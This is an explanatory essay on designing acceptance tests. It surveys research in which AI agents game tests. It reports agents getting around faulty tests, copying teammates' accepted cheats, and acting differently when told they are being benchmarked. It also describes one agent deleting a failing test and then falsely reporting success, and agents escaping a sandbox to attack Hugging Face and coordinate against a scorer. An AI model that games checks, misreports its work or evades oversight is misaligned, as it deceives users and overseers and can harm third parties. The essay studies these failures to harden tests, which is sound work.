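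The best-known current figures cover more ordinary tasks. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

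Each model went through every scenario five times, for 125 runs per model, so a rate of 0.8% means one case of cheating. A model with a true cheating rate of 3% would cheat at most once in 125 runs about one time in nine, so the order of the best models is uncertain. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Agents may also behave differently when they know they are being measured. peralice used a test environment that tempted models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

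Like peralice's result on the Terminal-Bench speed task, these findings are tentative, and they come from one unusual environment. If they hold up, telling the model about the benchmark has much the same effect as cleaning the camera lens only for the test boards. Anthropic has evidence that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model also reacts to tests. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company examined the model's internal activity during its safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, that activity linked an awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

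Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2% of them, and severe cases of agents evading oversight in a similar share. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work and then reported that it had converted the tests, so a user who looked only at the test results would have seen no failure.

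### When agents see one another's work

Agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent can copy another's shortcut. Faisal describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

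*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with more than 20,000 agents. Like ImpossibleBench, the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

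When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it. This matters beyond teams of agents because anyone who builds to an acceptance test is also promised that passing code will be accepted.

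In later rounds, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code and the test's verdict on each submission. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The verdict affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told in one added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

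Vaid offers two explanations, and the experiments support both to some extent. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the effect of changing the label. A cheat also gives them a working method for a problem that honest code can't solve, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours and no verdicts, a single planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

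Other experiments tested how long the effect lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated; after one warning 12 did, and after two warnings 2 did. Warnings helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, when 82% still cheated after a warning.

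Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that honest work could not pass. The results therefore show how agents respond to a teammate's cheat in that situation, but not how often cheats would appear in an ordinary project. Daine Mawer's 200 runs did not reproduce the spread of cheating. That doesn't refute the original result, because even many runs with a model like Claude Opus 5.5 would show no copying, but it is a reason not to expect the 94% figure elsewhere.

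### Why the rates differ so much

The table lists some of these rates. They measure different things, so none of them is a general cheating rate for AI agents.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated, over 25 scenarios | 0.8% |
| Zhang | Real coding sessions in which an agent severely overstated its success | About 2% |
| Vaid | Agents working alone that got around a faulty test | 7% |
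| peralice | Runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut, in one environment where it tended to cheat | 34% |
| Vaid | Agents that got around a faulty test after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |

Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a test. In one of its scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. ImpossibleBench would not count that, because no test result was wrong.

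The rate of cheating also depends on whether it is measured against passes or all attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of their attempts on average, so they cheated their way to a pass in about 15% of all attempts. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs on the benchmark Cybench. The 15% figure is still about fifty times as high, so most of the difference must have another cause. Internet access may account for some of it, because it let some of the 22 models find published solutions.

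Instructions also change how often models cheat. In the same study, the strictest warning against cheating reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but raised it for four models. Vaid's sentence about acceptance had a large effect without mentioning cheating.

Agents tend to cheat more when a task is hard to do honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or changing a function used in the scoring. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A benchmark of easy tasks can therefore make a model look more honest than it would be on hard ones.

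Agents also cheat less when they have less opportunity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that closing off simple exploits cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without making agents less successful at the tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on one programming benchmark fell from 91% to 82% when a stricter setup limited access to known fixes.

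But fewer successful exploits don't mean fewer attempts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models new programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the fix, and some also searched the whole file system for hidden tests.

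Finally, every reported rate of cheating depends on how well the researchers detect it. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language models can be unreliable at this, and instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when they are used. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of exploits. If a detector like that had no false alarms and reported cheating in 10% of runs, the true rate would be about 16%. peralice at first took several flagged runs by Fable 5.2 for false alarms because the model's account of its work was so convincing, and dismissing them would have lowered the rate. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the account differed from those in the code.

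The same two models can compare differently in different studies. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. On the benchmark that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments.

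## How to keep an acceptance test informative

### Held-out tests

Hiding some tests from the builder guards against special-casing, but less so when the hidden and visible tests come from the same pool. *EvilGenie* held out a random 30% of each programming problem's tests, up to ten per problem. In three cases, an agent's program relied on a pattern in the tests instead of solving the problem and still passed the held-out tests. If such a program is right on 98% of the pool, it has about an 82% chance of passing ten more tests from that pool.

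A held-out test is more useful if it covers something the visible tests leave out. SpecBench's held-out tests do this by combining features. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The factory could likewise hold back photographs taken at the end of a shift, when the lens is dirty. To be fair to the builder, the contract would have to say that the system must work with a dirty lens.

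Held-out tests also become less informative as the factory reports their results. If the factory reports that the system fails when the lens is dirty, the builder will collect dirty-lens photographs and train on them. The system gets better, as the factory wanted, but the factory's held-out dirty-lens photographs are now effectively part of the visible test. They are poor evidence of how the system will handle other conditions the builder hasn't prepared for, so the factory has to find new conditions and pay for new labels.

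StrongDM, a software company, relies heavily on this kind of protection. Its AI agents write all the code, and no person reviews it. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls that the agents soon took shortcuts to pass narrow tests. The company now often keeps its acceptance tests outside the code that the agents can edit, and a language model estimates how many runs would satisfy a user. McCarthy does not say how many faults this catches.

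### Separate authors

Suppose the builder believes that hairline cracks don't count as faults. If the builder also writes the test, the test will contain the same mistake and the system will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this can happen without any pressure to pass, because the system and the test come from the same misreading.

Passing tests written by a system's own builder can be weak evidence that the system works, as coding agents show. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages and usually stop when their own tests pass. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way also passed a hidden set of tests. In comparisons of attempts at the same stage, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's own tests had passed, compared with 47.9% when they had failed. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) warns that a model that writes faulty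 code may repeat the error in tests it writes afterwards, which is a reason to write the tests first.

A second test author helps only if they work from the specification and haven't read the builder's code, explanations or tests. Two agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistakes, since they learned from the same data. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether separating the agents is enough or whether they need to run on different models.

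When someone other than the builder writes the tests, they may insist on details that the specification never settled. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a specification alone. A correct program written by people passed only 30% to 56% of the resulting suites. Claude Fable 5's suites were the most likely to accept the correct program, but they rejected only 13% of the wrong ones. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 84% of the wrong programs, but the correct program passed only 42% of those suites. The figures for wrong programs are rough because they come from at most 20 projects per model. The builder should therefore read the rules behind a test before work starts and have a chance to dispute them.

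### Tests written by AI

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how well AI agents can write tests for others. In each of the 291 tasks, an agent gets one written requirement, a software project and an example program, but isn't told whether the example is correct. The agent has to write a "validation harness", a set of situations to try and checks to apply to the results.

The researchers then run the checks on a correct program, on one that breaks the requirement, and on others that differ from the correct program only in ways the requirement allows. A harness counts as reliable if it rejects the broken program and accepts all the rest.

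| Model | Broken program caught | Acceptable program rejected | Reliable harness | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | $1.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | $1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | $0.43 |

No agent wrote a reliable harness for more than 63% of the tasks. The broken programs were hard to catch because each had already passed its project's own tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But the agents' most common mistake, which would matter with any model, was to copy the example program's behaviour into their checks, including details that the requirement left open.

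When the researchers used a broken program as the example, the share of reliable harnesses fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's share fell from 52% to 21% on the 100 tasks used for this comparison. When its checks rejected the example, it usually treated the checks as faulty. A customer who has an agent write acceptance tests should therefore not show it the builder's program, although the suites in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* suggest that some of the tests will then be too strict. At these prices, a customer could have several models write tests and ask a person to settle the cases where the tests disagree.

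### Generated tests

In property-based testing, the author writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs to look for an exception. This makes special-casing much harder. The lookup table that passed three tests for squaring a number, for example, should satisfy

$$\text{square}(x+1) = \text{square}(x) + 2x + 1.$$

The table satisfies this rule when x is 2 or 3 and breaks it for every other whole number, so random inputs would show almost at once that the table is wrong. Meyer's formula gives the right squares for 0 to 5 but breaks the rule for every whole number from 5 upward.

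Someone has to think of the rules, and a wrong rule produces false alarms. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes rules after studying a program, tests them, and reconsiders each failure to see whether the rule was wrong. One common rule is the "round trip", which says that if a program saves a file and opens it again, the contents should be the same.

Metamorphic testing checks whether the system's verdicts on two related photographs compare as they should. People can specify this relationship even though nobody can write a rule that identifies every cracked joint. For example, rotating a photograph by five degrees shouldn't change the verdict. Comparing each of the 1,000 test photographs with three slightly rotated copies gives 3,000 comparisons without new labels. The photographs still show only 1,000 boards, so the extra comparisons don't make the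 estimate of missed faults more precise.

*ESRPCB* (2025) lists lighting, camera quality, motion blur and board position among the factors that make circuit-board inspection harder, so the factory could vary each of these. *TestifAI* (2026) applies such changes at several levels of severity. Doing the same would show the factory how far a board can turn on the belt before the verdicts become unreliable.

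The change must not affect the right answer. In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the example of adding glasses to a picture of a face. A recognition system should usually still identify the person, but the test makes no sense for passport gates, where travellers must remove anything that hides the face. Heavy blur can hide a crack. If the factory's machines always hold boards the same way round, a board that arrives upside down may itself be a fault.

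When two verdicts disagree, at least one is wrong, but as *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) notes, the test doesn't show which. Both may also be wrong when they agree, since a system that misses a crack at every angle passes the rotation test. Developers can also train a system to pass the test. According to *UniPCB* (2026), developers already widely train circuit-board inspection systems on rotated, flipped and blurred pictures. This should make the verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't show that the system can find cracks.

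Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, and 18% failed on average. They checked 937 of the failures by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. Ordinary labelled tests found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found 11% of failures that the labelled ones had missed. The factory should therefore use metamorphic tests as well as its labelled photographs.

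### Testing the tests

Planting small faults in a program, as mutation testing does, shows how strict its test suite is. Testers call each changed version a "mutant" and calculate

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail a test}}{\text{mutants that behave differently from the original}}.$$

A program that squares a number by calculating x × x might have tests for 2, 3 and 4. If a tester creates a mutant by changing the calculation to x + x, the test for 2 still passes but the test for 3 fails. If the mutant uses x × |x| instead, all three tests pass, although the program now gives −4 for −2. A third mutant, |x| × |x|, always gives the same answers as the original, so it doesn't count towards the score. The tests therefore detect one of the two mutants that count, and adding a test for −2 raises the score to two out of two. Mutation testing takes a lot of computing on larger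 programs, and no general procedure can identify every mutant that behaves like the original.

Deciding what to change is harder with a trained model. Testers can put mistakes into the training data or training program and train the model again, or alter the numbers in a finished model. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) found that mistakes introduced before training resemble real faults more closely than changes made afterwards. Because training involves chance, they had to train each version several times and estimate how likely each test input was to expose the fault.

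Retraining is slow. In one comparison on a small model that reads handwritten digits, it took more than 123 hours, while altering finished models took less than 49 minutes. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, tried to save this time by training a second model to predict how a mistake in training would change the first. On 12 models with real faults, the mutants made this way resembled the faults more closely than mutants from an older tool that alters finished models. But they were not significantly better than random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much the predictions add.

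Panichella and Liem have a more basic objection. In their comparison of training with test-driven development, the training data are the tests, so a tester who adds wrong labels changes the tests, not the program. They also point out that some of the most serious mistakes, such as collecting biased data, don't consist of small errors that anyone could plant one at a time.

The factory can still use the basic idea without solving these problems, by running its suite on a few systems it knows are bad, such as a program that calls every board sound. That program passes the first draft of the accuracy test, so running the suite on it would have revealed the draft's worst flaw in a few minutes, before anyone signed the contract.

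### Attacking the tests

Testers can plant only the faults they think of. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use AI agents to search for others. A "hacker" agent tries to pass a test without doing the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the test to block that method, and a "solver" then attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver passes, and then the hacker tries again. The loop ends when the hacker finds no new method or when it reaches the researchers' limit on rounds.

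The hacker is weaker than the models it has to anticipate, but it can read the test, which partly makes up for this. Agents whose tasks use the same scoring software also share their repairs.

The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small Google model, and then attacked the repaired tests with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, where they gave the attacker publicly known exploits that they had kept out of the loop, the repairs cut its success rate from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the repairs cut its success rate from 39% to 17% when it had no hints, but only from 50% to 39% when it had known exploits. On those tasks, the loop was much better at blocking exploits an agent would try by itself than exploits people had already found.

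The repaired Terminal-Bench tests also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. On KernelBench, the loop checked its repairs against a single reference program instead of using a solver, and the final tests rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then had to use a model to loosen the tests, which brought the acceptance rate back to 98% and still blocked the attacks. Some tests cannot be repaired because good and bad work produce identical visible results.

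In a follow-up study, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first moved the scoring to a separate environment that the agent couldn't change. They then reviewed each repair, checked that known honest solutions still passed, and had a new solver try the task. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks without hints fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while honest attempts passed almost as often as before. But the three attacking models still succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts when they could read the repaired tests, so repairing a test doesn't make it safe to publish.

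The factory could hire a second firm to try to pass its tests with a system that doesn't detect faults. After each repair to the tests, it could check that a system it trusts still passes.

### Human review and measurement after release

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no single kind of checker is enough. A good checker should be cheap to run at scale, reflect what people really want, and stay reliable as builders get better at exploiting it. Automatic tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges can cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts do well on both counts but are too slow and expensive to check everything.

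The team therefore combines several checkers. While training a model to repair software, the team ran automatic tests, monitored how the model arrived at each repair, and penalised suspected shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed with a suspected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor to assign penalties and to calculate these figures, so a pass that relied on an undetected shortcut would count as a pass without one. The team expects a stronger model to find new shortcuts, so it updates the monitor during training.

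Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected some working patches for ignoring conventions. AI reviewers may not be a good substitute. In *PROBE* (2026), two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically agreed about six times as much with each other as with the faults that human maintainers had fixed. Of those fixed faults, another model found 87% of the ones Luna had found in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of the ones Luna had never found. A second AI reviewer may therefore miss most of what the first one missed.

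The number of faulty boards that reach customers can only be measured after release. Returned boards are direct evidence, but they may arrive months later, and a customer who returns nothing may not have noticed a fault. Software users often give no clear verdict either. When *The Verification Horizon* analysed about 536,000 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

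The factory could instead have inspectors recheck boards that the system has passed. If the system only just met the repaired accuracy test, about 7 in every 10,000 of those boards would be faulty. Inspectors would have to recheck about 14,000 boards to find ten faulty ones, which would take nearly 120 hours at 30 seconds a board.

It would be quicker to put 20 boards with known faults on the line during each shift and remove them afterwards. If a dirty lens raised the miss rate to 20%, the system would almost certainly miss at least one of the 20. If the system caught all 60 over three shifts, the factory could be 95% confident that it was missing fewer than 5% of faults like those. This method can't measure how the system handles kinds of fault that the factory hasn't planted.

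### The circuit-board tests, rewritten

Before signing the new contract, the factory runs its tests on several systems that should fail and one that should pass. It also pays a second firm to attack the tests. The builder receives the written rules and a few hundred labelled photographs, but not the test photographs.

| Clause | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectors choose and label 500 faulty and 500 sound boards, photographed on the line across all shifts, including with dirty lenses. | The system relies on the blue mat, or the builder's misreading enters the test. | The inspectors mislabel boards, or the factory launches a new product. |
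| The system misses at most 16 of the faulty boards and stops at most 38 of the sound ones. | The system calls every board sound. | The system is weak on a rare design. |
| It misses at most 3 of a further 153 faulty boards of the new design. | A good average hides many missed faults on that design. | It is weak on a group that nobody considered. |
| Its verdict stays the same for 97% of photographs after a small change in angle or brightness. | Verdicts depend on the board's position or the lighting. | It misses the same crack every time. |
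| In ten one-minute runs that copy the line's timing, at most 270 of 30,000 verdicts arrive more than 100 milliseconds after the photograph is due. Late boards go to an inspector. | The test leaves out delays, or the system answers "sound" when it runs out of time. | A new camera takes larger pictures. |
| The factory counts missed faults and false alarms during these timed runs. | The builder uses a fast version for one test and an accurate version for the other. | The builder later installs a different version. |
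| The builder gets three attempts, each on new boards, and learns only whether the system passed. | The builder fits the system to the test photographs. | A bad system passes by luck. |
| The builder receives a quarter of the price after six months, if the system still catches enough planted faults. | The builder loses interest after the first pass, or the system gets worse unnoticed. | The system misses kinds of fault that the factory doesn't plant. |

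The 97% in the fourth clause is a judgement, because the factory doesn't yet know how much disagreement matters on its line. The factory can check the other limits by calculation. A system that misses exactly 5% of faults has at most about a 10% chance of passing in three attempts. If a system misses 2% of faults, both overall and on the new design, and stops 6% of sound boards, it has about a 58% chance of meeting the limits on missed faults and false alarms in one attempt, and about a 93% chance in three.

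These protections take a lot of work. At a fault rate of 2%, finding enough faulty boards for all three attempts means inspecting about 98,000 boards, or more than 800 hours at 30 seconds each. The factory could save most of that time by allowing only one attempt, but it would then reject the better system about four times in ten.

Even the full set of clauses can't reveal a crack underneath a component, because the camera can't photograph it and an inspector looking from above will label the board "sound". The system can then pass every test and ship the board, and the factory may learn of the crack only when a customer returns the board.
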